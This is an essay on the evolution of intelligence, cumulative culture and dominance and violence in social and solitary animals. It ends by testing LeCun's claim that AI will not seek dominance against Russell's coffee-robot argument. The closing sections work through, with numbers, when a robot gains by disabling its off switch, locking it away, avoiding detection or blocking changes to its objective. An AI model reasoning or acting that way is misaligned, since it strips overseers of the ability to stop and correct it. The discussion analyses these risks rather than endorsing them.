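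Later results raise doubts about how much the tests can detect. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports that by 2020 researchers had given some or all of them to ten more primate species and four parrot species. Bonobos performed much like chimpanzees. But *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that the results of 18 macaques and baboons were largely comparable to those of apes, which have much larger brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports a similar match for ravens. Either these animals are about equally capable, or the tests are too coarse to separate them. If the tests are too coarse, the children's equal score on physical tasks is weak evidence of equal ability. But the children's lead in copying is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

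### A bow that was hard to reinvent

Accurate copying allows cumulative culture, in which knowledge builds up beyond what any individual could have invented. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, illustrate this with Inuit technology, including the bow that the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada used to hunt caribou.

The hunters needed a bow that could shoot a heavy arrow fast enough to kill from a distance. The simplest solution is a long bow of dense, elastic wood such as yew, but the Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler, so they made short bows. A short bow bends more sharply and breaks more easily, and thickening it for extra power increases the strain. The Inuit therefore made the bow thin from front to back but wide near the middle, and curved it so that stringing it bent it against its natural curve, which stores more energy. They also lashed a web of sinew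 to the side facing away from the archer, which stretches when the bow bends, because sinew withstands stretching better than wood, horn or antler does.

One epidemic in the 1820s was enough for the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland to lose such knowledge. It killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members, and their custom was to bury people with their possessions. The survivors remembered bows, kayaks and three-pronged fish spears but could not make them. For about 40 years they could not hunt caribou, and their population shrank. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population grew again. This shows only that one small community failed to reinvent the tools in 40 years, but its members had a strong incentive and knew that a solution existed.

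Boyd and colleagues also describe John Franklin's British expedition of 1845, which had two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in the territory of the Netsilik, a Central Inuit people who had lived there for almost a thousand years. Everyone on the expedition died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to hunt seals and make skin clothing, and survived with his crew. The comparison is imperfect because Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed, and lead poisoning from tinned food may have weakened them. Still, Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Netsilik but lacked much of the knowledge they needed.

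### How copying can improve a technology

Copying does not automatically make a population more successful. Suppose an animal that works out for itself where to find food gains 10 units of energy but uses 4 doing so, leaving 6. When copiers are rare, they gain the full 10 without using the 4, so copying spreads. But as more animals copy other copiers, more of their information is out of date. Copying stops spreading when its average gain falls to 6, and the population is then no better off than if every animal had learned alone.

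Boyd and colleagues conclude that copying helps a population adapt only if it also helps the population produce useful knowledge. This can happen when people experiment where experimenting is easy and copy where it is hard. Copying also lets people start from a good design, which is easier to improve than to invent. A hunter who copies the best bow maker in his village and ties the sinew as a successful neighbour does may end up with a better bow than either of theirs, without knowing why it works.

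The Greenland kayak improved partly by accident. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer fixed a wooden plate, modeled on a ship's rudder, to the stern of his kayak to keep it steady while he aimed a gun. The plate worked poorly, but younger hunters copied it anyway. Embarrassed by their crude versions, they hid the plates below the waterline and found that the kayak now held its course. Over the next 50 years, small improvements produced the modern keel.

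This process favors people who copy even what they don't understand. In experiments with puzzle boxes, children copy even visibly unnecessary steps, while chimpanzees mostly skip them. The chimpanzees are more efficient, but the children's habit is safer when the purpose of a step is hard to see. For example, pregnant and nursing women in Fiji avoid certain fish that can contain toxins. They follow much the same rules but give different reasons for them.

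### Did reasoning about causes come first?

The main alternative is the cognitive niche hypothesis, developed by John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker. It holds that humans succeed because individuals can reason about cause and effect and so invent tools, traps and poisons for almost any habitat. Others can then learn these inventions with little effort. Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, argues that intelligence, social life and language evolved together. People can also trade useful knowledge, which gives those who have it more reason to cooperate.

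Some of the best evidence for this view comes from the tests of toddlers and apes. Children did better than apes on most causality tasks, and Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans may be distinguished by a general ability to understand hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. They suggest that even this general ability may have evolved first for understanding people, but test scores from living species cannot show which use came first.

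The loss of the Inuit tools is strong evidence that reasoning alone does not explain how humans adapted to so many habitats. It is much weaker evidence about which ability evolved first, because cumulative culture needs some discoveries to accumulate. In the cultural brain model, too, the runaway growth of brains and knowledge began only if trial and error worked fairly well. Individual reasoning could therefore have started the process, and social learning could have taken it much further.

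### When other humans became the main rivals

The biologist Richard Alexander emphasized competition more than learning. He argued that human ancestors gained so much control over their surroundings that other humans, rather than predators, climate or hunger, became the main influence on who survived and had children. In his words, humans became "their own principal hostile force of nature". Flinn, Geary and Ward (2005) developed this idea in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races*.

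Alexander used "ecological dominance" in a narrower sense than power over a habitat. He called a species dominant if natural selection on it comes mostly from its own members. Kudzu, a vine that overruns other plants, is successful but not dominant in this sense, because selection on it still comes mostly from its surroundings.

The hypothesis has to explain why the same thing did not happen to chimpanzees, since early human ancestors probably lived in groups no larger than those of other apes. Flinn and colleagues point to coalitions, which form, split and negotiate at several levels. A person has to compete within a coalition and also help it defeat others. Success depends on being cleverer than one's rivals, as in Humphrey's ratchet.

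Most arms races in nature have an external limit. Male guppies with bright tails, for example, attract more predators as well as more females. Flinn and colleagues argue that social skill had no comparable limit, because better-organised groups also obtained food and defended themselves more effectively. In González-Forero and Gardner's energy model, however, competition over food produced no extra food to fuel larger brains. Alexander's hypothesis therefore depends on the practical benefits of cooperation as well as on rivalry.

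*Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution* (2022) presents a newer version of the hypothesis, in which the skills people compete in include language and acquiring cultural information. This makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to distinguish from the cultural hypothesis, since a better learner might both win rivals' respect and find more food.

### What the fossils can test

Flinn and colleagues derive several predictions from Alexander's hypothesis. Signs of greater control over the habitat should appear before or alongside larger brains. Lasting pair bonds and male coalitions should not appear before brains grew. Brains should have grown most in rich, crowded places, where social competition was strongest, while ecological hypotheses predict the most growth in harsh or changeable ones.

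The timing broadly fits. *Homo erectus*, which appeared about 1.8 million years ago, had smaller teeth and jaws than its predecessors, regularly used tools and spread from Africa as far as Java. Its early members had brains of about 600 to 1,057 cubic centimetres, compared with 343 to 560 in *Australopithecus*. Males and females also became closer in body size during the time of *Homo erectus*, which may indicate pair bonds or male coalitions. But Flinn and colleagues acknowledge that the same changes fit the view that better food allowed brains to grow, or that hunting required more intelligence.

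To separate their hypothesis from the hunting hypothesis, they argue that advances in hunting brought no matching jumps in brain size. This is doubtful. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) describes such a jump with *Homo heidelbergensis*, which appeared about 600,000 years ago and had an average brain volume of 1,227 millilitres. The first throwing spears, tools with handles and built shelters also date from this species' time.

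Evidence about climate fits Alexander's view somewhat better. Will, Krapp and colleagues (2021), in *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*, matched 166 fossil brain sizes from the last million years with reconstructions of the local climate. Brains were not larger in colder places, although the team had enough data to detect even a moderate effect. Brain size was related to plant productivity and to how much rainfall varied over thousands of years, but these explained little of the variation in brain size. Harsh climates are therefore unlikely to have been the main cause of brain growth in this period, which makes social explanations more plausible, but also those based on diet and technology.

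A direct test would compare brain size with population density. But estimates of how many people lived in the Pleistocene (about 2.6 million to 12,000 years ago) are largely speculative, according to *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition* (2025). This uncertainty also weakens Dunbar's 2026 account of human brain growth.

Researchers also disagree about the pattern of brain growth that a social cause would have to explain. Puschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analyzed 285 fossil specimens covering about seven million years in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*. After allowing for body size and ancestry, they found that brains grew gradually within species and that this growth was faster in later species. Such acceleration would be expected if larger brains produced a richer social life or culture, which then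 favored still larger brains.

Tattersall and colleagues instead see irregular jumps in brain size that mostly came with new species, in at least three separate lineages. They regard this as evidence for competition between species and against a social cause within species. The disagreement depends partly on classification, because apparent growth within one species is a difference between species if the fossils belong to two. Puschel and colleagues got much the same result under several classifications, but Tattersall and colleagues think the record contains even more species than anyone now recognises. Parallel growth is also weaker evidence against a social cause than they suggest, because the same pressure could have acted on every lineage if all of them lived in competing groups.

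### Social ancestors and company in childhood

Even if social life made human ancestors intelligent, an individual may not need company to become intelligent. Evidence from monkeys suggests that some abilities develop without it. In the 1960s the psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues raised rhesus monkeys in total isolation for up to the first year of life. The monkeys later behaved very abnormally with companions, but they could still learn to solve laboratory problems once they were used to the testing equipment. Like the geckos raised alone, though, they had inherited their brains from social ancestors.

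The sanctuary apes are evidence that a social upbringing cannot substitute for inherited ability. They grew up with human carers and had some of the richest surroundings of any captive apes, yet the chimpanzees succeeded in only 10% of the social learning trials. They did as well as the children at pointing to the cup that hid a reward, perhaps because they were used to getting food from people. Human contact may have taught them particular skills without making them as ready to copy as children are. Orangutan species raised in similar zoos also differ in how well they solve problems, which suggests that some of this ability is inherited.

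For humans, both ancestry and upbringing seem to matter. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. Nobody can ethically test this, and real cases of isolated children usually also involve neglect. But a person without language, tools or teaching would lack much of what makes human intelligence so effective. The knowledge such a person needs from others does not have to come from living companions, since Franklin's library could have helped his men if it had contained what the Netsilik knew.

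### Why humans have so much power

Humans occupy a larger range than any other land vertebrate, and Boyd and colleagues attribute this mainly to culture. People had reached almost every habitat on land by about 5,000 years ago, except Antarctica and some islands. Their bodies changed relatively little as they spread, while their clothing, weapons and knowledge of local animals changed a great deal.

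Brain size is a poor guide to this power. Tattersall and colleagues report an average brain volume of 1,499 millilitres for 29 *Homo sapiens* skulls from the late Pleistocene and 1,330 millilitres for more than 500 modern people, a fall of about 11%. The researchers attribute the fall to a more efficient, symbolic way of thinking. Over the same period, people took up farming, built cities and came to control much of the planet.

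Much of humans' power over other species also depends on working together. Seals keep several breathing holes open in the sea ice, so Inuit hunters waited in teams to watch as many holes as possible. A solitary animal as intelligent as a human could watch only one, and it would have to invent the harpoon by itself. It might still be dangerous to any animal it met, but without knowledge and help from others it would have far less power over other species than humans have.

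## Dominance and violence in social and solitary animals

The word "dominance" covers several things that can occur separately, so humans' great power over other species does not show that they want power over one another. A *dominance relationship* is a lasting pattern in which one animal yields to another. Bonobos form such relationships, and females often rank above males. Yet in a 2016 blog post by Horgan and Ferguson, the anthropologist Brian Ferguson noted that nobody had recorded a bonobo killing another. *Lethal violence* can occur without any lasting relationship, as when a squid eats a smaller squid. *Ecological dominance* is a species' power over its habitat and over other species, whatever its motives. European earthworms have changed the forests of northern North America by eating the leaf litter that many native plants need, but earthworms have no ranks and do not kill one another.

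A *desire to dominate*, meaning a motive to gain rank or power for its own sake, is the hardest to identify, because biologists have to infer motives from behaviour. A young monkey that keeps challenging a stronger one and always loses may have the desire without dominating anyone. An animal that drives others away from a tree dominates them even if it only wants the fruit.

Solitary animals have no group in which to compete for rank. This would make them less dangerous only if rank, the desire for it and violence go together.

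### Killing in 1,024 mammal species

The broadest evidence that solitary animals kill each other less comes from Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*. They compiled published records of the causes of more than four million deaths in 1,024 wild mammal species, about a fifth of all mammal species. For each species, they calculated the percentage of recorded deaths caused by members of the same species. They then used a phylogenetic regression to relate this percentage to whether the species was social or solitary and whether it defended territories.

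On average, mammals caused 0.30% of deaths in their own species (standard error 0.19 percentage points). The percentage was higher in social than in solitary species, and in territorial than in non-territorial species (p < 0.05 for both). The effect of social life did not detectably depend on territoriality. Solitary animals that defend territories therefore combine a trait associated with less killing with one associated with more.

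Social life and territoriality both have small effects in absolute terms. On average, killing accounted for less than 1% of deaths in all four combinations of the two traits. The biologist Jerry Coyne, in *The evolutionary level of human violence* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016), reads the results as showing a larger effect for territoriality than for social life. When Gómez and colleagues used killing rates in other mammals to predict the human rate, adding both traits to the model raised the prediction only from 1.9% to 2.1% of deaths.

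Individual species vary far more than these averages do. Other meerkats caused more than 19% of meerkat deaths, according to a chart reproduced on Why Evolution Is True. *How Human Violence Stacks Up Against Other Killer Animals* (Engelhaupt, 2016) reports that the figure reached 17% in some lemurs. About 60% of the species had no recorded killings. Chimpanzees are much more violent than bonobos, although both live in groups.

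### Criticisms of the data

One objection is that the study's total combined infanticide, cannibalism and fights between rival males with accidental deaths and the deaths of infants abandoned by their mothers. Live Science's *Do Animals Murder Each Other?* reports that most of the killings were of infants. In meerkats, for example, dominant females routinely kill the pups of subordinates. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham told Engelhaupt that few species frequently kill adults, and that those few include wolves, lions and spotted hyenas, which are all social and territorial. His examples suggest that the link with social life might also hold for killings of adults alone.

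However, conditions other than group living also favor killing adults. *Killing conspecific adults in mammals* (Gómez, Verdú and González-Megías, 2021) found records of such killings in more than 350 mammal species. Males were more likely to kill adults in species where the sexes differ in size and where males have evolved weapons for fighting one another. Females were more likely to do so in species with infanticide, mainly to defend their young. Males can compete for mates, and mothers can defend infants, whether or not the species lives in groups.

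Missing records are a more serious problem for the comparison, because solitary animals are often hard to watch. Even among dolphins, which are social, an observer could miss a lethal fight if the loser swam away and later died of internal bleeding, as the biologist Richard Connor told Engelhaupt. In the 2016 study, the number of animals sampled in a species did not affect the average level of killing, which is somewhat reassuring. But even a species with thousands of documented deaths from hunting and road traffic can have very few observed fights.

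The percentage of deaths caused by a species' own members also depends on how many animals die from other causes, so it is not a rate of killing. Suppose that two species each lose 2 animals in every 1,000 to their own kind each year. If other causes kill 98 in the first species and 398 in the second, the percentages are 2% and 0.5%, although the rate of killing is the same. Groups often protect their members from predators, so social species could have a higher percentage partly because fewer of them die in other ways.

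These problems make the size of the effect very uncertain, but the direction is plausible. One of the researchers told Pacific Standard, in *The Nature of Human Violence*, that constant contact with group members or neighbours creates opportunities for conflict. But social life can also restrain violence. In the human records, violence caused 12% of deaths in the medieval period and 1.33% in the last century. Gómez and colleagues link the low levels of violence in modern societies to states that claim a monopoly on the legitimate use of force.

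### Squabbles and killings in primates

Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, tested whether mild aggression and killing go together in 100 kinds of wild primate, including humans. If killing were simply an extreme form of everyday fighting over food and rank, animals that rarely squabble should rarely kill. They collected data on mild aggression and the killing of adults, both within and between groups, and on infanticide. Mild aggression included threats, chases and bites that did not endanger life.

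Infanticide occurred in 65% of these primate species, killing of adults from other groups in 22%, and killing of adults from the same group in 19%. Species with one kind of killing tended to have the others, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.52 after allowing for shared ancestry. The correlations between mild aggression and killing were weaker and inconsistent, ranging from −0.32 to 0.26. The three kinds of killing were clearly related when the attackers were male, but mostly not when they were female.

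The link appears weak partly because the estimates are uncertain. For mild aggression within groups and infanticide, for example, the 95% interval ran from −0.39 to 0.77, so a strong relationship remains possible. Majolo and colleagues also had to record killing as either present or absent, so a species with one observed killing counted the same as one that kills often. They left out solitary species because they wanted to compare conflict within and between groups. The study therefore cannot show whether solitary primates kill less, but it gives little support to the idea that an animal with few everyday conflicts is unlikely to kill.

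Accepting a lower rank does not always prevent violence. *Intra-community infanticide in wild, eastern chimpanzees* describes how an adult male, Frank, approached a female, Irene, who had a six-day-old son. She twice gave a pant-grunt, the call chimpanzees use to acknowledge a superior. Within 15 minutes of joining her party, Frank chased her into the undergrowth and came out holding her dying or dead infant, which he began to eat.

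### Do orangutans want to dominate?

Orangutans are intelligent and live mostly alone, but males injure each other in serious fights. This makes it doubtful that they have no wish to dominate, as some arguments about AI assume. *Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk* (Knott, Scott and colleagues, 2019) reports that at Gunung Palung in Borneo, 81% of the males that researchers had followed for at least five days had wounds from other orangutans. Some had lost an eye, and others had deep wounds on their backs or missing fingers and toes. Because injuries accumulate over a lifetime, the figure does not show how often males fight, but it does show that serious fights are a normal part of a male's life there.

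Males also have dominance relationships. Adult males are either flanged or unflanged. Unlike unflanged males, flanged males have large cheek pads and a throat sac for loud calls, and they can be twice as large. Scott, Banes and colleagues (2024), in *Flanged males have higher reproductive success in a completely wild orangutan population*, report that flanged males fight or avoid each other and drive unflanged males away from females. A rival may leave without a fight, so one male can dominate another with no visible aggression.

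This power has limits. Scott and colleagues examined 759 occasions when a male and a female were together and found that flanged males could not keep other males from joining the pair. Flanged males still fathered at least five of the six infants whose fathers the team could identify, but no single male fathered most of them. Females' preference for flanged males may explain this success as much as rank does.

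A male orangutan that drives off a rival may only want to mate, so these observations do not prove that male orangutans want rank for its own sake. But the same is true of male baboons and chimpanzees, so anyone who infers a desire to dominate from the behaviour of group-living males should infer it from that of male orangutans too.

### Forced matings and a missing infant

Male orangutans also use force against females. *No More Sneaking Around* (Kralick, 2026) cites the following counts, which the primatologist John Mitani reported in 1985.

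| Males | Forced matings | Unforced matings | Share forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (unflanged) | 144 | 7 | 95% |
| Large (flanged) | 13 | 15 | 46% |

Early researchers described forced mating as the strategy of the smaller males, but both smaller and larger males mate with and without force, and how much force they use depends on the circumstances. Kralick reviewed 124 publications and found that the older description still appears mainly outside primatology, often in arguments about why men are violent. Mitani's percentages are therefore a poor guide to orangutans in general, though they show that coercion can be common in a species that lives mostly alone.

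Living alone may even make coercion easier, since a lone female has no allies nearby. Kunz, Duvot and colleagues (2020) write in *The cost of associating with males for Bornean and Sumatran female orangutans* that researchers generally attribute forced mating in orangutans partly to their semi-solitary life. Sexual coercion is almost absent in bonobos, which are much more sociable. Researchers have reported no injuries from forced matings in orangutans, and males seem to use only as much force as they need. But males also impose their company on females. At Tuanan in Borneo, females with male companions spent more time moving relative to feeding, and their stress hormone levels rose when the males stayed for several days.

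There is weaker evidence that male orangutans kill infants. In July 2015 researchers at Gunung Palung found a female called Walimah with part of her left foot missing and without her infant, which would have been about four months old. Knott and colleagues estimated that the bite to her foot was at least 5 centimetres wide, which fits an orangutan's jaws but is too wide for a clouded leopard, the largest cat on Borneo. A new male had appeared in the area two weeks before the birth. He was with Walimah 23 days after the researchers found her injured, and they later saw the two mate. Orangutan mothers normally go more than seven years between births, so a male that kills another's infant may be able to father the next one much sooner.

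Nobody saw the attack or found the infant's body, and the injury and the death could have been separate events. No other infant is known to have died at the site in 30 years of research. The wound is good evidence that an orangutan attacked Walimah, but infanticide must be rare if it happens at all.

Females behave very differently from males. Knott and colleagues recorded only 97 cases of aggression between females in 7,041 observation periods, and none involved physical contact. But serious attacks do occur. At Tuanan, a young female and an unflanged male killed an older female. The young female started the fight, but the male inflicted the worst injuries.

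Living alone does not seem to explain how much orangutans fight, since both sexes are intelligent and semi-solitary but only males regularly wound each other. The most likely reason is competition for mates, because females conceive so rarely that many males compete for each chance to mate. The claim that orangutans have no wish to dominate is therefore plausible for females but hard to defend for males.

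### Fewer meetings or more peaceful ones?

Biologists long assumed that mammals live alone because they cannot tolerate one another. This view came largely from studies of European hamsters in the 1950s, which found that mothers become aggressive toward their young when the young reach puberty and that adults are highly intolerant of each other. If it were generally true, solitary species would be unusually hostile.

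The bush Karoo rat is solitary but often peaceful. Makuya and colleagues saw juveniles at their mother's lodge in 240 observation sessions, and recorded friendly contact in 20 of them and aggression in only one. In arena tests, neighbouring females showed little aggression, whether or not they were related. Females were less tolerant of unrelated neighbours at their own lodges, especially in the breeding season. The team concludes that young rats leave because they want to disperse and are not attracted to company, rather than because their mothers drive them away. Pumas and some relatives of the weasel also often meet peacefully.

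These examples show that solitary animals can be tolerant, but not that solitary life makes them so. The amount of harm an animal does to its own species depends on two things:

harm = number of encounters × average harm per encounter.

Suppose a group-living animal meets others 1,000 times a month and injures one in every 1,000 meetings. A solitary animal meets others only 10 times a month but injures one in every 10 meetings. Both cause one injury a month, but a meeting with the solitary animal is 100 times as likely to end in an injury.

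Gómez and colleagues counted deaths rather than encounters, so their study cannot show whether solitary mammals are more peaceful when they meet. The Karoo rats, for example, seldom interacted, but about a third of their interactions were aggressive. Avoiding others may also help explain why infanticide is so rare in orangutans, since Walimah kept away from other orangutans on all 35 days that researchers followed her with her infant.

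If solitary animals do less harm mainly because they seldom meet, they could become more dangerous when something brings them together. The octopuses that crowded around the dens at Jervis Bay fought and sometimes hit one another with shells and silt. Company can also be stressful. Kunz and colleagues note that Bornean orangutans in zoos had higher stress hormones when they lived in permanent groups than when their keepers let the groups change. Higher stress does not necessarily lead to violence, but it is a reason not to assume that a solitary animal would stay peaceful in a crowd.

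### Harm without rank

The 2016 study counted only killings within a species, so a predator that killed every day could still score zero. Clouded leopards live alone and hunt monkeys, small deer and young pigs, which they kill with a bite to the neck or back. A clouded leopard apparently killed seven young, formerly captive orangutans at a feeding station in Sumatra. Knott and colleagues recount that the researcher who reported the deaths attributed them all to one leopard that had discovered how vulnerable the orangutans were on the ground. The leopard needed only hunger and the ability to learn, not rank over the orangutans or a desire for it.

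Fear can also make a solitary animal dangerous. Sun bears usually avoid conflict, but they have poor eyesight and sometimes attack people who surprise them at close range. One attack took place at the Gunung Palung research station in 2000. *Killing behaviors in rodents* (d'Isa, Bebas and colleagues, 2026) describes killing within and between rodent species, ranging from predation to infanticide.

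Even the ability to do harm need not come from competition with others. Orangutans can bite more than four times as hard with their back teeth as clouded leopards can, because they crush very hard seeds. The same strength allows a male to bite off part of another orangutan's foot.

Solitary life is therefore a reason to expect fewer killings within a species, particularly if the animals seldom meet and do not defend territories. It is a poor guide to whether an animal will treat those it meets gently or have dominance relationships, and an even poorer guide to the danger it poses to other species, which depends mainly on what it eats, what frightens it and what it can do.

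## The argument that an AI without social ancestry would not seek dominance

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio now fear that AI could escape human control. LeCun does not, partly because he thinks such fears confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence helps an animal or machine reach a goal but does not supply the goal. Natural selection gave animals an instinct to survive, and our primate ancestors used their intelligence to gain rank and so to reproduce. AI systems have not gone through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador see no reason for them to have a drive to survive or to dominate.

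LeCun's later versions of the argument rely more on social life. In a 2023 TIME interview (*Yann LeCun*), he tied the desire to dominate to species that are social and hierarchical. He said orangutans are smart but not social, and have no wish to dominate anybody. In February 2026 he told a conference in India that people desire domination because they are social animals who crave prestige, and that machines would desire it only "if we hardwire it into them" (ThePrint, *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence*, 2026).

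Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence supplies means, not goals.
2. The desire to dominate evolved in social species with hierarchies.
3. Orangutans are intelligent and solitary, and they lack this desire.
4. AI systems have no social ancestry.
5. An AI will therefore not seek dominance unless people build in the desire for it.

LeCun makes a separate argument about design. In a post quoted in Futurism's *Yann Thoughts*, he predicted that AI assistants will have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". It is not obvious why an AI with no tendency to dominate would need a drive to submit. The design argument could be right even if the biological one is wrong, and vice versa.

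### Means without goals

The premise that intelligence does not supply goals is the least disputed part of the argument, and many of the people who worry most about AI accept it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a similar claim the orthogonality thesis. As Tarsney (2025) explains it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, training a system to be very good at finding means to ends does not guarantee that it will have any particular ends, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. The premise therefore gives no more reason to expect a harmless AI than a dangerous one.

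LeCun and Zador add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. This may be true, but it is weak evidence about AI. It suggests that ambition and intelligence vary separately among humans, who all have roughly similar abilities and many goals besides power, but it does not show what a far more capable agent would do if power helped it reach its goal.

### Elephants and orangutans

The 2019 article itself contains evidence against a simple link between social life and dominance. LeCun and Zador note that female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance. They also concede that male orangutans sometimes fight over females. They conclude that seeking dominance is more closely related to testosterone than to intelligence.

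That conclusion may be right, but it does not support the later claim about social species. In both elephants and orangutans, the sex that lives in closer company fights less. Competition for mates explains this pattern better than group life does. LeCun's 2023 statement dropped the exception for males, although males in at least one wild population commonly have wounds from other orangutans. His premise about orangutans is therefore false in the 2023 version and at best half true in the original.

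The premise about hierarchical species is more plausible if it refers only to a craving for status. An animal that rarely meets others has little use for prestige, which requires an audience. But even if every known craving for status evolved in groups, this would not show that a drive for power can arise only in groups. The same caution applies to intelligence, which evolved by different routes in octopuses and apes.

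### What a model inherits from human writing

No AI system has ancestors that competed for rank. But the leading language models begin their training by imitating a huge amount of human writing, so they may have acquired some human tendencies indirectly. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), points out that people wrote this text while pursuing goals, and that self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are common themes in it. A model that learns to continue such text may also learn to act on those themes.

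Bengio presents this as a hypothesis, and imitation could equally pass on kindness, manners and moral rules. Still, the premise that AI lacks social ancestry is much weaker for a language model than for a program that learned chess by playing against itself. LeCun could reply that he does not expect language models to lead to superintelligence. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) describe systems that learn how the world works by making predictions from video. Such systems might absorb less of human social life, depending on what the videos show.

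Bengio uses words like "seek" and "want" as shorthand when describing machines, as one might say that a plant seeks sunlight. Training by trial and error can make a machine act as though it had the goals it was rewarded for reaching, whether or not it feels anything. In this sense, a machine could seek power without having a desire like a baboon's.

### Fetching the coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, rejects the conclusion that an AI will seek dominance only if people build in the desire. He argues that power can be an *instrumental goal*, something an agent seeks only because it helps achieve another goal. He made this argument in 2019 in the comments under LeCun's Facebook post about the article. The whole exchange appears in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

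Russell describes a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. Its best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance of interference. The robot presses it because it cannot deliver the coffee if it is off, and Russell stresses that this requires no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power.

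The reasoning is easier to assess with numbers. Let V be the value of the coffee to the robot, p the probability that the person switches it off, and c the cost of preventing this. If the robot leaves the person alone, it can expect (1 − p) × V. If it prevents the shutdown, it gets V − c. Prevention is better whenever

c < p × V.

With p = 0.1, the robot gains by preventing the shutdown if doing so loses it less than a tenth of the coffee's value. In Russell's version, pressing the button loses the robot nothing, so it gains by pressing at any probability above zero. The table uses invented numbers, with a coffee worth 100 points, to show how other conditions change the result.

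| What the robot does | Chance of delivering the coffee | Costs and penalties | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 90% | 0 | 90 |
| Disables the switch cheaply | 100% | 4 | 96 |
| Disables the switch at great effort | 100% | 15 | 85 |
| Disables it cheaply, but people may stop the robot | 70% | 4 | 66 |
| Disables it cheaply, with a penalty for interfering | 100% | 54 | 46 |

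Russell's example shows that a machine can have a reason to resist shutdown without a survival instinct, which is enough to refute the claim that people would have to build the motive in. It does not show that every machine will resist, because the robot disables the switch only in the second row.

### Brakes, penalties and retaliation

LeCun did not dispute the calculation. He mainly argued that it would matter only if people clever enough to build superintelligent machines were also foolish enough to give them bad objectives without safeguards. Designers would add terms to the objective that penalise harmful behaviour, as in the last row of the table, and keep a way to add more when problems appeared. He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would kill people but which nobody would build.

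A penalty works only if it covers what the machine does. Suppose the designers set a large penalty for injuring a person but forget to penalize locking the door to the room that contains the off switch. The robot can then lock the door so that nobody stops it from fetching coffee, without incurring the penalty. Zador unintentionally gave another example when he suggested that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable forcefield around the off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes researchers are trying to avoid.

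Zador's better objection was that attacking people is risky for a robot unless it is all-powerful, because they may fight back or build other robots to protect themselves. In the fourth row of the table, a 30% chance that people stop the robot makes interference much worse than leaving the switch alone. He concluded that killing people would almost never be the best plan. The risk of retaliation is a good reason to expect a weak machine to behave, but it protects people less as the machine becomes more capable, and it also gives the machine a reason to avoid detection.

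LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. This is correct for a single errand but not for a lasting task. Suppose a robot is to fetch one cup a day for 100 days, with a 10% chance each day that someone switches it off for good before it delivers. It can expect to deliver about 9 cups, compared with 100 if nobody can switch it off, so it could expect to deliver up to 91 more by preventing shutdown. Another participant in the debate gave the more realistic example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, a task with no natural end.

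LeCun's remaining safeguards were physical. He argued that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to attack, much as a virus can kill a far more intelligent human. He also argued that people could build a second machine solely to neutralise the first, and that it would win with similar computing resources because specialised machines always beat general ones. Specialists beat generalists at fixed tasks such as chess, but a defender has to prepare for attacks that its designers may not foresee. Bengio took Russell's response to mean that armed defensive machines could have the wrong goals. LeCun compared the defensive machines to police with authority only over other AI systems.

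### Are instrumental goals weaker than instincts?

The answer from LeCun that drew most on biology was that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in drives do. He asked why, if this were not so, solitary animals such as orangutans would not try to dominate.

The evidence does not support this. Male orangutans do try to dominate rivals, plausibly as a means of gaining access to females. A female that feeds alone may gain little from power over others, and so may have no instrumental motive to seek it. Her lack of interest would therefore not show that such motives are weak.

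People also pursue some instrumental goals with great determination. Many spend years working for money or examination results, which nobody wants by instinct, because of what they make possible. In the coffee example, the strength of the motive is p × V, the value the robot would otherwise expect to lose, so a valuable enough goal can produce a strong instrumental motive. LeCun could be right about animals, whose ability to plan is limited, but wrong about a machine that plans better than they do.

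### Correcting mistakes

The participants then turned to whether people would notice and correct a bad objective in time. LeCun said that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He regarded this as ordinary correction, like societies revising laws when companies find loopholes, and argued that a machine's objective should be easier to change than a person's. Russell thought the example proved his point, because Facebook's engineers had given it the wrong objective even though it reached billions of people.

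Both were partly right about the example, since the mistake happened and people corrected it. The example is reassuring only if a more powerful system would leave its operators just as free to correct its mistakes. A machine with a reason to keep itself running may also have a reason to prevent changes to its objective, since a robot built to fetch coffee will not fetch it once its objective has changed. Russell proposed that we stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine uncertain about what people value would have reason to leave things alone when it did not know whether changing them would do harm.

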